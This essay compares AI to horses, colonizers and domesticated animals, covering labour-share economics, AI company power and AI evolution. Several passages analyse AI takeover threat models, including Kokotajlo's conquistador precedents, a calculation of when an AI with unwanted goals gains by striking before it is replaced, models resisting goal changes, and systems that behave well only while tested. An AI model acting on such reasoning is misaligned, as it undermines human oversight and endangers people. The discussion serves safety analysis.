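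Early tractors were far better at ploughing than at weeding, so they weren't close substitutes for horses. Engineers took about thirty years to make them so. That AI is an uneven substitute for people today therefore doesn't show that it will remain one. Tabarrok's worst case allows for this kind of change. In it, AI's intelligence stops improving while robots catch up, so machines match people in most jobs without adding much to growth.

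He also argues that people can use new technology in ways horses could not. A farmer still earns a living although food has become cheap, because a tractor lets him produce so much more of it. Horses did benefit from some inventions. A horse could move about fifty times as much by towing a canal boat as by pulling a cart, but it could not drive a tractor. For people, the question is whether better tools raise *a* as fast as better AI raises *b*, and whether the tools still need a person to use them.

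John Horton's *AI, Labor, and the Parable of the Horse* blames the horse's fate on extreme specialisation, since horses only pushed and pulled. Most low-paid jobs mix physical, mental and emotional work, and someone who loses one can move to many others at similar pay. A delivery driver earning about $16.40 an hour could become an office clerk, a medical secretary or a construction labourer. Horton likens accountants to the horses because one earning $36 an hour would struggle to find another job at that pay without retraining.

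Horton wrote when accounting still seemed far from automation, and the prediction that skilled specialists would be the exposed group has held up well. The reassurance for everyone else is weaker, because it assumes that machines take over jobs one at a time without affecting neighbouring ones. The number of jobs also depends on how we describe the work. "Pushing and pulling" covers ploughing, haulage, coaches and canals, and horses moved between these for a century. Someone could just as well describe human work as two jobs, moving things and processing information, which is roughly how Leontief saw it.

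### What it would take for human work to disappear

Albrecht, whose essay summarises a working paper, defines the horse outcome as demand for human labour falling to zero across the whole economy. No spending could then reach a worker at any point in the supply chain. For a cup of coffee, machines would have to replace the barista, the roaster, the trucker, the farmer and whoever built the truck.

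Albrecht traces where the money saved by automation goes. When AI does part of a job more cheaply, the firm needs fewer workers for each unit it sells, but its prices fall and it sells more. If that doesn't save the jobs, customers still have money left over to spend on something else. So far they have tended to spend it on services, which pay a larger share of their income to workers than factories and farms do. Albrecht also finds that workers receive 67% of the value added in the American industries that buy the most software, compared with 55% in those that buy the least. Horses had no other work to move into, because people who saved money on transport didn't spend it on anything else a horse could provide.

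The software figures come from decades when people had to operate the software, so they are weak evidence about systems that operate themselves. Zero is also a very demanding standard. About three million horses and mules were still on American farms in 1960, so even horses don't meet Albrecht's definition of the horse outcome. Someone who fears ending up like the horses would take little comfort in knowing that a tenth of the jobs will remain.

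Albrecht does go beyond zero, with a rough calculation of how much might survive. Suppose that 85% of all spending goes to things made without any human labour. The other 15% goes to things such as care for the elderly, surgery, teaching and live performance, and at least 30% of that money pays for human work. Labour's share of total spending is then at least

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5%.

The labour share, the part of all income that people earn by working, is about 60% today. Total labour income is this share multiplied by the size of the economy. If the share fell to 4.5%, the economy would have to grow by a factor of 0.60 ÷ 0.045, or a little over 13, to keep total labour income level. That would take 88 years at 3% annual growth, or 27 years at 10%.

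Albrecht calls 4.5% the lowest possible bound, but that is true only if his two assumed inputs are right. Modest changes to those inputs would change the figure a lot.

| Spending on things with human labour in them | Part of that spending that pays for labour | Labour share | Growth needed to keep labour income level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 1.5% | 40-fold |
| 15% | 30% | 4.5% | 13-fold |
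| 15% | 60% | 9% | 6.7-fold |
| 30% | 60% | 18% | 3.3-fold |

The 60% is also approximate, and the calculation assumes that the number of people doesn't change. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the economy is 32% larger by 2030. With that much growth, the labour share could fall from 60% to about 45% before total labour income dropped. The outcome therefore depends on how fast the economy grows compared with how fast automation reduces the labour share, and workers would do worst if growth were slow and automation fast. Even if total labour income stayed level, a few famous performers might collect most of it.

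### Whether people would go on paying for people

Albrecht's 15% represents what people would still want from other people if machines could do everything. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell thinks this share will shrink towards zero. He begins with the best argument against his view. Once people have plenty of machine-made goods, one more is worth very little to them, while a concert by human musicians is as scarce as ever. People could therefore shift their spending towards human work until almost all of it goes there.

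One of his formulas shows both this argument and his answer to it. A consumer's satisfaction is

*u* = *N*(1 − *e*^(−*K*/*N*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*))

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* is the quantity of human work. *N* is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods could ever give, however many of them the consumer had, and it rises when somebody invents new kinds. Prices follow the value of one more unit, so spending on machine-made goods is proportional to *K* × *e*^(−*K*/*N*) and spending on human work to *L* × *e*^(−*L*). With *L* fixed at 1, the shares come out as follows.

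| Machine-made goods (*K*) | Ceiling set by their variety (*N*) | Share of spending on human work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9% |
| 50 | 10 | 52% |
| 100 | 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 100 | 1% |

Nearly all the money ends up going to human work in the first three rows, where machines make more and more of the same things, but almost none does in the last row, where they also make new things.

Trammell thinks history looks like the last row. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. The original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth now because there are so many other drinks, even though people still like it. He adds that human services take time, so someone who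 could spend the evening enjoying marvellous machine-made entertainment might turn down even a free concert.

His subject is the labour share, which he distinguishes from wages. He thinks wages would probably rise in absolute terms under the simplest assumptions, though he considers it possible that they would fall to zero. A small share of an enormous economy can still be a good living, so his forecast differs from what happened to horses.

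In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, expects human work to keep a substantial share, though perhaps a smaller one than today. He believes spending will move to what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for a person's involvement. He told Patel that singers are too narrow an example. Doctors now spend much of the day on forms and phone calls. AI could take over all of that, and patients might still pay more to have a person deliver the diagnosis and support them.

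Imas offers two kinds of evidence. One is an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes account for over 75% of the historical movement of economies from farming to manufacturing to services, with changes in prices explaining the rest. The other comes from experiments in which people bid real money for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, and of an AI-made print by 21%. (In the interview he described the number of copies as making no difference to the AI print, which is stronger than the figure in his essay.)

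People bought more services as they grew richer, but until recently only people could provide most services, so the trend can't show whether buyers wanted human company or had no alternative. Art prints are among the goods for which buyers care most about the maker, so evidence from them reveals little about demand for human nurses or tax advisers. Trammell and Imas both cite work by Joachim Hubmer, which found that richer households spent a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. The labour share of the whole economy still fell, because new technology had a larger effect. Imas accepts that the labour share goes to zero if the variety of machine-made products grows fast enough and human services don't keep pace. Trammell and Imas agree about the mechanism but disagree about its size, which nobody has measured.

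### When AI is the horse

Jarrahi and Ahalt's picture of AI as a horse under a human rider avoids this dispute, because the rider isn't competing with the horse. But the rider has to add something, as real riders clearly did, since a horse delivered nothing without one. Albrecht writes that a human–AI team that produces only slightly more than the AI alone does not justify the human's wage. If an AI system produces $100 of value an hour alone and $104 with a person in charge, the person is worth at most $4, which would not cover the $5 upkeep in the office example.

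Albrecht expects people to stay in control where mistakes have severe consequences, as in surgery, aviation and structural engineering, and where the law requires a responsible person. Tabarrok hopes everyone will move up to directing AI, as the head of a research lab or a company directs staff. There might be fewer of these positions than he hopes. A horse carries one or two people, while one person might direct thousands of AI agents, so people could remain firmly in charge of AI even if most of them had no part in directing it.

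Jones's story also has riders, the new employees who used to wait for a colleague's answer. They now had Claude, and asked it far more questions than they had ever asked Jones. AI was useful to them, but it replaced the colleagues who used to answer their questions, as engines replaced horses.

Horse owners also fared differently depending on what else they owned. DeLong remarks that the steam engine would make a horse breeder poor. A farmer who replaced his horses with a tractor kept his land and his harvest, but a breeder's main asset was losing its value. Most workers live by selling their own labour, so they are closer to the breeder than to the farmer unless they also own part of the machines.

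### Measurements that would separate the roles

Each role assignment implies something different about prices and pay, so better data could show which one fits a given group of people.

| Measurement | If people are the horses | If people are riders, or sell something only people can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of having AI do a task, checking included | falls below the worker's upkeep cost in nearly every task | stays above it in many tasks that people want done |
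| Output of a person with AI, minus output of AI alone | shrinks to less than the person's upkeep cost | stays well above it |
| New tasks that appear after automation | AI does those too | employers hire people for them |
| Extra price that customers pay for a human | small, or limited to a few trades | large in care, teaching, medicine and other big sectors |
| Typical pay after inflation | falls while the economy grows | holds or rises, even if the labour share falls |

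Economists have little of this data. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Ryan Stevens (2026) examines whether individual firms are spending on AI in place of labour, and notes how limited the evidence is on such a common question. Imas wants surveys to measure how much more people would pay for a service with one task left to a person than for the same service fully automated. Trammell suggests looking down the supply chain. When all inputs are counted, owners of capital receive about half of the value of American computers and electronics, and workers receive the rest. Workers' share has not yet fallen to zero for any product.

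Two popular measures of how workers are doing can mislead. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calls a falling labour share the surefire marker that firms are adopting AI agents. That may well be right, but the share can fall while workers' total income rises, so it doesn't show whether they are worse off. Imas adds that economists can't agree whether the share has fallen in recent decades, because the accounting rules changed. Output per worker is even more misleading. Leontief pointed out that as tractors replaced horses, dividing each harvest by the number of horses left on the farms would have made their "productivity" appear to soar.

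Employment figures give a late warning of displacement. The number of American horses kept rising until the mid-1910s, when farmers could already buy tractors. Comparing what farmers paid to have an acre ploughed by tractor and by horse would have revealed more. The equivalent for people is to compare the price of a finished piece of work done by AI, including checking, with the price of the same work done by a person.

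## Colonization: is the colonizer AI, an AI company or humanity?

Prices and wages can help show who resembles the horses, but they are poor evidence about colonization, because colonized people lost land and self-rule. Writers who compare AI to colonization agree that a stronger party will take something from a weaker one, but disagree about who the parties are.

| Role assignment | Colonizer | Colonized | What the colonizer takes |
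|---|---|---|---|
| AI-as-colonizer | AI systems with goals of their own | humanity | resources and government |
| Company-as-colonizer | AI companies and the rich states behind them | users, data workers and poorer countries | data, cheap labour, water and control over the rules |
| AI-as-colonized | AI companies, or humanity in general | AI systems | labour and what it earns |

### A small force with a modest lead

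Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses three conquests of the early 1500s to argue that AI could take control without first having more power than everyone else combined. People who doubt that AI could take control often assume it would need that much power.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer the Aztec empire of several million people. He fought some of the peoples on his route and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. In the capital, Tenochtitlán, he took the emperor hostage and ruled through him until an uprising drove the Spaniards out in 1520. The next year he returned with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors, and took the city.

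Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he entered the Inca empire in 1532. He got a meeting with the emperor by promising peace, then ambushed the emperor's retinue and seized him. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, helped draw up a plan in 1506 to capture the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, and he had carried it out by 1513.

Kokotajlo attributes the conquests to three conditions. The invaders had better technology, though not enormously better, since armoured soldiers could still die and gunpowder was scarce. They were more cunning, by which he means better at planning, bargaining and judging what they could get away with. And their opponents were divided. To support the point about cunning, he imagines Cortés giving his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them and going home. He thinks they probably wouldn't have conquered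 Mexico, although they knew the country far better than Cortés did. Kokotajlo, who says he isn't an expert, guesses that the difference was experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports around Africa.

If he is right, an AI system could win without wonder weapons. Better software for flying drones, breaking into computers, analysing intelligence and persuading people might be enough. Kokotajlo pictures two groups of humans fighting each other, rather than robots fighting humans. The group with AI advisers wins, and the advisers "somehow" become the real rulers, which is the step that most needs explaining.

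Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt (2024) make the same comparison in *Genesis* for a different purpose. They write that AI, like the conquistadors, is "triggering whispers both of excitement and of mistrust" as it arrives. The blog Bayesian Investor (2024) reads them as saying that people are as unprepared for AI as the Aztecs were for the Spaniards. Their comparison describes how people receive a newcomer but doesn't explain how the newcomer wins, so the case for AI as the colonizer rests on Kokotajlo's conditions.

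### What disease and local allies did

After readers raised the obvious objection, smallpox, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories of the conquests, but his own account of the three campaigns gives some reason to think he should have kept it.

| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Afonso in the Indian Ocean |
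|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | steel, horses and guns, all new to the defenders | the same | better ships, armour and cannons, though some enemies had more guns |
| Divisions among the defenders | subject cities resented the Aztecs | civil war | local conflicts |
| Epidemic | smallpox, partway through | under way when he arrived | none |
| What he won | an empire | an empire, after decades of fighting | ports |

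Cortés took the emperor hostage before smallpox swept the country, so disease can't explain his early success. It could still help explain why the city that had thrown him out fell a year later.

Simple arithmetic also seems to support Kokotajlo if a region's strength falls in proportion to its population. A region with 10,000 times an invader's strength would still have 1,000 times as much after an epidemic killed 90% of its people. But an army that has lost its commanders, or a city that has lost the people who fed it, may no longer be able to act together at all.

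Kokotajlo uses Afonso to show that conquerors can manage without a plague. But Afonso took much less than Kokotajlo's other two conquerors, and he was typical of Europeans outside the Americas. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion* reviews Jason Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*, a book on European expansion between about 1500 and 1800. Sharman finds that Europeans built notable land empires only in the Americas, where disease mattered more than military superiority. In Africa and Asia, where disease worked against them, they mostly held small coastal footholds. The publisher's summary, on London Review Bookshop's *Empires of the Weak* page, adds that they ruled the sea largely because the local powers cared little about it. Across Kokotajlo's three cases, then, the size of the conquest follows the epidemic more closely than it follows skill.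 Three cases can't prove much, but they don't support dropping the caveat about disease.

Afonso may still be the closest precedent for AI. He tried to hold only the places through which Indian Ocean trade had to pass, and didn't try to govern the peoples around the ocean. An AI system that controlled enough data centres, chip factories or payment networks could similarly take a great deal from people without ruling them.

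Historians put even more weight on local allies than Kokotajlo does. By Kokotajlo's figures, Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlán. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, by the historian Matthew Restall, the conquest was in many respects a civil war between native peoples, who pursued their own political aims on both sides. Restall rejects the idea that the Spaniards won by cunning. The Native American news outlet ICT reports his point that the Aztecs were accomplished diplomats themselves, and says he blames their defeat on disease, political rivalries and Spanish steel. The study guide SuperSummary lists epidemic disease first among his explanations and native disunity second.

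Restall, like Kokotajlo, attributes the conquistadors' success to technology and divided opponents, but he cites disease where Kokotajlo cites cunning. Kokotajlo says that if the conquistadors had no edge in cunning, his conclusion becomes stronger, because an AI system would need even less of an advantage than he supposed. That follows only if no other factor explains what he attributes to cunning. If an epidemic explains it, an AI system would need some comparable disaster to weaken its opponents.

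Kokotajlo himself also raises the question of how the Spaniards came to rule their allies. A thousand Spaniards in an army of 100,000 might easily have ended up as mercenaries, but they broke their treaties and took control. Kokotajlo credits this partly to cunning but mostly to "other things", which he doesn't identify. These probably included further epidemics and the arrival of more Spaniards. Establishing their rule also took much longer than seizing an emperor. In Peru the Spaniards put down rebellions and fought one another until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

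### Which of the conditions hold for AI

Divided opponents are the easiest of Kokotajlo's conditions to find today, since AI companies compete with one another and so do the governments that would have to restrain them. A technological lead exists in some fields. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it judged too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. But people can use AI systems to defend themselves, whereas the Aztecs had no steel or horses of their own. Japan was far behind the West when American warships arrived in 1853, but it kept its independence by adopting Western technology.

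Kokotajlo doesn't list motive as a condition, because nobody doubts that Cortés wanted to conquer Mexico, but the list for AI has to include it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) names three features that would make an AI system a strategic threat to humanity: goals that conflict with people's, the ability to reason strategically, and at least moderate power. Salib and Goldstein think AI companies are on course to build systems with all three, since nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system the goals its developers intend. They also cite experiments in which models resisted attempts to change their goals.

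The most important disanalogy is that AI systems run in buildings that people own, on electricity that people supply, while the Spaniards had a base across an ocean that nobody in Tenochtitlán could shut down. AI systems therefore lack an independent base, one of the causes of the conquest, as long as their owners are able and willing to switch them off. Owners may lose the will to do so first, because a company that earns most of its income from an AI system has a strong reason to keep it running, much as the people of Tlaxcala, the city that sheltered Cortés after his defeat, had their own reasons to keep him fighting.

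### When the colonizer is a company

Companies have conquered countries before. In 1757 Robert Clive of the East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal after persuading the ruler's commander, Mir Jafar, to betray him, and the Company went on to collect Bengal's taxes. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* treats this kind of partnership as normal. According to the New York Journal of Books review, small bands of adventurers and chartered companies led European expansion, and they depended on cultivating local allies. In this kind of comparison, AI is a tool, like a ship or a cannon, and the colonizer is whoever owns it.

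The journalist Karen Hao makes the comparison at length in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). An excerpt on Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao* page calls empires the only metaphor she has found that captures what the leading AI companies are. In an interview with Kuo (2025), in *Why AI Companies Are ‘Modern-Day Empires’*, Hao lists five features that the companies share with empires:

- They claim resources that aren't theirs, such as the personal data of people who never agreed to its use in AI.
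- They exploit labour.
- They control the production of knowledge, by employing many of the researchers who might otherwise study them independently.
- They present themselves as a good empire that has to beat an evil one, often China.
- They claim a civilizing mission.

Hao's second feature combines two losses, low pay and replacement. Kenyan workers labelled data for OpenAI for as little as $2 an hour, Machine Learning Times reports from an interview with her. She also includes the companies' aim of building machines that replace human workers. Empires needed the labour of the people they ruled, which gave those people some bargaining power, since a plantation without workers was worth little. If a company succeeded in replacing labour, its former workers would lose even that power, and the horse would be a better comparison than the colonized worker.

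The resemblance to colonization is weakest in the use of force. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022) grants that the AI industry doesn't seize land as the conquistadors did or use mass slavery, but Hao has since told Bianet that the companies "literally grab a lot of land" for data centres. Buying land or getting a permit to use it may still be unjust, but the people who live nearby can go to court, vote and protest, as a community in Cerrillos, Chile, has done for years against a planned Google data centre.

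The first edition of Hao's book greatly overstated that data centre's water use, making it look about a thousand times that of the 88,000 residents, because a government document had given cubic metres as litres. Hao (2025) published a correction. If the centre drew all the water its permit allowed, it would use 5.33 billion litres a year, about 1.05 times the residents' 5.10 billion. Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, puts the ratio at about 0.22. On either estimate, a company would take a noticeable amount of a town's water, but far less than the first edition implied.

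Writers often group *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) with Hao's work, but Hao's argument is an analogy, while *Decolonial AI* mainly makes a causal claim about continuity. The paper defines colonialism by the seizure of territory, the exploitation of nature and labour, and direct control of social structures. Its subject is coloniality, the patterns of power that outlasted colonial rule. Colonial rule left some countries with lower wages and weaker labour laws, and companies now send work there for that reason. This could be true even if no AI company resembled an empire.

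Mohamed and colleagues cite people who label data for very low pay, many of them in former colonies, though they acknowledge that the work also brings income and flexibility. They also describe companies testing systems in countries with weaker laws. For example, they write that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tried out its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017 before using them in the United States and Britain. The dates support this only for Nigeria, because Kenya voted after the American election and the Brexit referendum of 2016. They quote Kai-Fu Lee's 2017 warning that developing countries might have to bargain with whichever country supplies most of their AI software, China or the United States, and become economically dependent on it. At the G20 summit in 2019, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows that they thought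 ignored their interests. Mohamed and colleagues warn against dividing countries simply into powerful and oppressed, and India fits both descriptions, as a former colony that was strong enough to refuse.

The conditions that would let AI companies act as colonizers are therefore largely in place. Companies can move work across borders, many countries have weak protections, and a few suppliers dominate. But without armed force, the arrangement is easier to leave than an empire was, as long as there is another supplier.

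Hao told Kuo that talk of models escaping human control is about "completely theoretical risks", and that companies used it to draw regulators' attention away from copyright, labour and the environment. The companies may well have gained from that shift, but that has no bearing on whether the risk is real. "Completely theoretical" is also too strong, given the experiments that Salib and Goldstein cite. Moreover, AI and AI companies could both be colonizers, and Lobo casts them both in that role in one chapter of *The Silicon Conquistadors*. He describes the ships of AI approaching humanity as a whole, which is as vulnerable as the Aztecs. He also describes a humanity split into at least two parties, with an underpaid digital workforce in Kenya and Colombia serving the companies.

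### AI systems as the governed people

Few writers describe AI systems as a colonized people. Those who come closest usually speak of slavery. *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, for example, calls the present legal status of AIs functionally equivalent to slavery. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* includes two colonial institutions among its comparisons: the encomienda, under which the Spanish crown granted colonists the labour of local people, and the mita, a system of compulsory labour in the Andes.

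Windfall Trust points out that under present law, a company would own an artificial general intelligence, sell its labour, keep the proceeds and delete it if it refused to work. The essay's main argument is that this would be bad for people. Unfree workers have little reason to work hard or invent anything, because somebody else takes the results. Their owners may also keep them from the jobs where they would be most useful. The essay cites Markevich and Zhuravskaya, who found that the abolition of serfdom in Russia raised national industrial output by 39% to 86% and total output by nearly 18%.

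Serfs had families to feed and better uses for their time than working the landlord's fields. An AI system would hold back effort only if it also had goals that its owner's claims interfered with. AI systems today are owned, which fully meets the legal half of the causal condition, but there is much less evidence that they have lasting goals of this kind. A model that its developers have trained to work hard might do so without reward. The argument depends on what the systems do, whether or not they are conscious.

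Windfall Trust proposes letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for harm. It considers a future in which they might consume half of all resources, and argues that people would still gain once faster growth had made the economy more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. If these rights raised growth from 4% to 5% a year, people would need about 72 years to break even, and if they raised it to 8%, about 18. Windfall Trust also proposes taxes to spread the gains, which could shorten the wait. But people who cast AI as the colonizer fear this same outcome, in which AI systems hold half of everything.

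*Ethically Enslaving AI* (2025) accepts the comparison with slavery but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues for keeping even conscious, self-aware systems as property, with welfare protections, while societies adapt to them.

### Coexistence or an early strike

All three role assignments rest on the assumption that the stronger party takes what it can, but rivals often end up coexisting. Competing firms usually divide a market instead of fighting until one is left, because each further round would cost more than it gained. Sharman's evidence shows that empires did the same, as Europeans deferred to strong Asian and African states for about three centuries. On this view, greater capability would make it easier for AI to attack people, but also to avoid them or trade with them.

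Salib and Goldstein argue that present law makes coexistence unlikely. Their reasoning is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. For humans, attacking could mean switching an AI system off or retraining it. Here is a version with made-up payoffs, the humans' first:

| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
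|---|---|---|
| Humans leave AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI stays peaceful, humans get a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If it attacks, they get 1 by fighting back and 0 by doing nothing. The AI faces the same choice, so both attack and each gets 1. A treaty wouldn't help, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary contracts instead. People might give AI systems computing power in exchange for medical discoveries, and billions of such deals would make peace more valuable. If trade raised the payoff from mutual peace to 6 each, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner.

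Peace would then be stable, but so would war, since a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting. The result also depends on trade being worth more than conquest, which was true in only some places during colonization. Europeans traded with Asian empires they were too weak to conquer, but in the nineteenth century, with a much larger lead in technology and wealth, Britain ruled India. Salib and Goldstein expect people to keep a comparative advantage in some work even if AI surpasses them at everything. But as the office example showed, such work can be worth less than a person's upkeep. If so, AI systems would have little to lose by ending the trade.

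Competition between conquerors makes waiting riskier. Cortés had sailed illegally, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. He defeated it and recruited the survivors. Pizarro's men fought a civil war before they had secured Peru, and Afonso took Malacca against the orders of a rival. Kokotajlo concludes that infighting needn't save the defenders. It can also hurry the attackers. Suppose a conqueror has a chance *p* of succeeding now and a better chance *q* later, and a chance *s* of still being in a position to try by then. If nothing else is at stake, it should strike now when

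*p* > *s* × *q*.

With *p* at 10% and *q* at 50%, it should wait as long as *s* is above 20%. For an AI system with unwanted goals, *s* might well be lower. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company would gain by replacing a system whose goals overlap with its own by 40% with one whose goals overlap by 80%, so the older system might have only months before it is replaced. An early strike also has a 90% chance of failure in this example, so the defenders would probably see several failures before a success. A secure income from trade would change the calculation by giving the system something to lose.

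Companies face a similar pressure from their rivals. Hao writes that empires justified expansion by the need to compete with other empires, and that AI companies cite competition with China in the same way. A company that expects a competitor to take the data, land or customers first has a reason to take them before anyone has agreed on the terms.

### Evidence that would separate the three

Disagreements between companies and their AI systems are the best evidence of which is the colonizer. If companies can shut down or retrain a profitable system whenever they choose, even when it would act to prevent this, then the systems are tools or subjects. If those attempts begin to fail, or if managers stop trying because they can't run the business without the system, then the AI is more likely to be the colonizer. Growing profits don't help distinguish these cases, because a company would get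 richer whether it was the colonizer or the colonizer's ally.

Looking at what happens when someone refuses an AI company would help show whether the company is a colonizer. If a government rejected a data centre, or moved its hospitals to another supplier's software, what it lost would show how dependent it was. Researchers could also compare data workers' pay with what the same people earn in other local jobs, and with how much value their work adds to the finished product. If countries can leave without losing much, and often get better terms by threatening to leave, "colonized" is the wrong word for them.

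Experiments could test whether AI systems respond to ownership as serfs did. Researchers could give a system difficult work, let it keep part of the proceeds to spend as it liked, and compare its work with what it does for nothing. If the system worked better when paid, that would support Windfall Trust's prediction, although a model trained on human writing might only be imitating how paid people behave. If pay made no difference, the system might have no goals that money could serve, or might not believe it would be paid.

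An AI company that seems to be the colonizer today could turn out to have been in the Tlaxcalans' position. The Tlaxcalans were on the winning side in 1521, and for a while their alliance with Cortés must have looked like a success. They lost their position when the Spaniards no longer needed them. The equivalent warning sign for an AI company would be that its systems can do more and more without its staff, its money or its permission.

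## Domestication: who is taming whom?

Domestication changes the animals themselves, whereas colonization took people's land and self-rule. Over many generations, people and wolves produced dogs. Writers who compare AI to domestication expect one side to change until it suits the other, but they disagree about which. In the AI-as-dog version, developers breed AI systems to be useful and obedient. In the humans-as-dogs version, people come to rely on AI until it keeps them as pets. The second version dates back to at least 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man".

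### The case that humans are the breeders

The breeding comparison is a reply to a more alarming one. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will act on AI systems as it acts on animals, and will favour selfish ones. He relied on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin had set out:

1. Individuals differ from one another.
2. Some of them leave more descendants because of those differences.
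3. Their offspring tend to inherit the differences.

AI systems meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, since companies build many models, drop the failures and base new models on the successes. Boudry and Friederich accept this in *The Selfish Machine?*, but point out that dog breeding meets the conditions too. Most breeds are gentle because people kill or refuse to breed dogs that attack humans. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who does the selecting, but Hendrycks's conclusion requires blind selection, in which whatever survives and copies itself multiplies without anyone choosing it. When people do the selecting, the result depends on what they want.

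Boudry and Friederich treat control of reproduction as the test of domestication. By that test AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. AI development also differs from natural selection in how traits arise. Animals inherit their traits mostly from their parents, with small random changes, while AI companies borrow ideas from competitors and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Boudry and Friederich argue that the more planning replaces chance, the less reason there is to expect AI to have the drives that evolution gave animals.

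Human Progress's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* makes the same case for a general audience and gives customers a larger role. If a chatbot encourages suicide or urges someone to leave their spouse, its developer rushes to correct the behaviour, because customers want a safe product. The essay also admits that breeding has limits, since cattle and pigs still fight for their lives after thousands of years, and dogs still bite. It argues that developers should do better by building AI systems with no wish to avoid being switched off, much like the cow in a Douglas Adams novel that recommends cuts of its own body to diners.

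Buyers select for safety less reliably than this suggests. The same essay mentions customers who complained that cautious models were boring, so buyers sometimes reward a developer for making its models less cautious. Some people want aggressive dogs, and an army might want lethal AI. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe".

Hendrycks expects competition to make this worse, because a company or government that refuses to use a deceptive but effective system may lose to one that accepts it. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer while firms and states competed. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the cost helped bankrupt the airline. But passengers hear about a bombing, and inspectors know which faults can cause a meltdown. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has too many uses for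 anyone to list its possible failures this way, and that engineers don't fully understand how it works.

They reply that breeders knew nothing about genes for thousands of years and still shaped their animals and crops. They also mention that breeders have accidentally produced poisonous potatoes. A farmer could throw out those potatoes and start again, so the reply works only if AI developers notice their mistakes while the damage is still small.

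### Where the comparison would break

Domesticated animals go feral when they escape and choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems would go feral in a similar way if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money. Hendrycks's argument would then apply, and they agree that the result could be very dangerous. Human error might release such systems, or somebody might set up the contest deliberately. Boudry and Friederich cite a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which an army walls off a robot factory, lets millions of robots fight over it, and allows the winners to reproduce.

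Even then, they doubt that selection would stay blind for long, since intelligent systems could plan their own successors. That supports their point about natural selection but is little comfort to people, because a system that directs its own evolution will select for its own goals, which may differ from those of its former owners.

In an April 2026 paper, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry took the escape more seriously. Their abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want human control of AI reproduction to be centralized, absolute and complete. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that they expect such evolution to be fast because a language model could work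 out what it needed to survive, then find code that did it, much as bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from other species.

Boudry responded with a letter titled *Domesticated, not feral*. The title of the other side's reply calls the threat "too grave to be left to intuition". *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) cites both. The two camps agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they reproduced on their own, but disagree about how close AI systems are to doing so.

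People could also lose part of the breeder's role without any escape. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers a future in which AI systems design their successors and humans keep only the breeder's power to select, by deciding how much computing power each line receives.

AI already does a small part of the selecting. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training to correct ten kinds of failure in other models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. People still chose the failures and the tests that measured them, so they decided what to select for. They would lose that control too if they could no longer judge whether a test measured the right thing.

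### Traits that the breeder cannot see

Darwin wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ. A developer has the same difficulty with an AI system that behaves well only while somebody is testing it. Suppose that a share *b* of candidate models would misbehave when unobserved, that the tests catch a share *c* of those, and that every other model passes. Among the models that pass, the share that would misbehave is

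*b*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *bc*)

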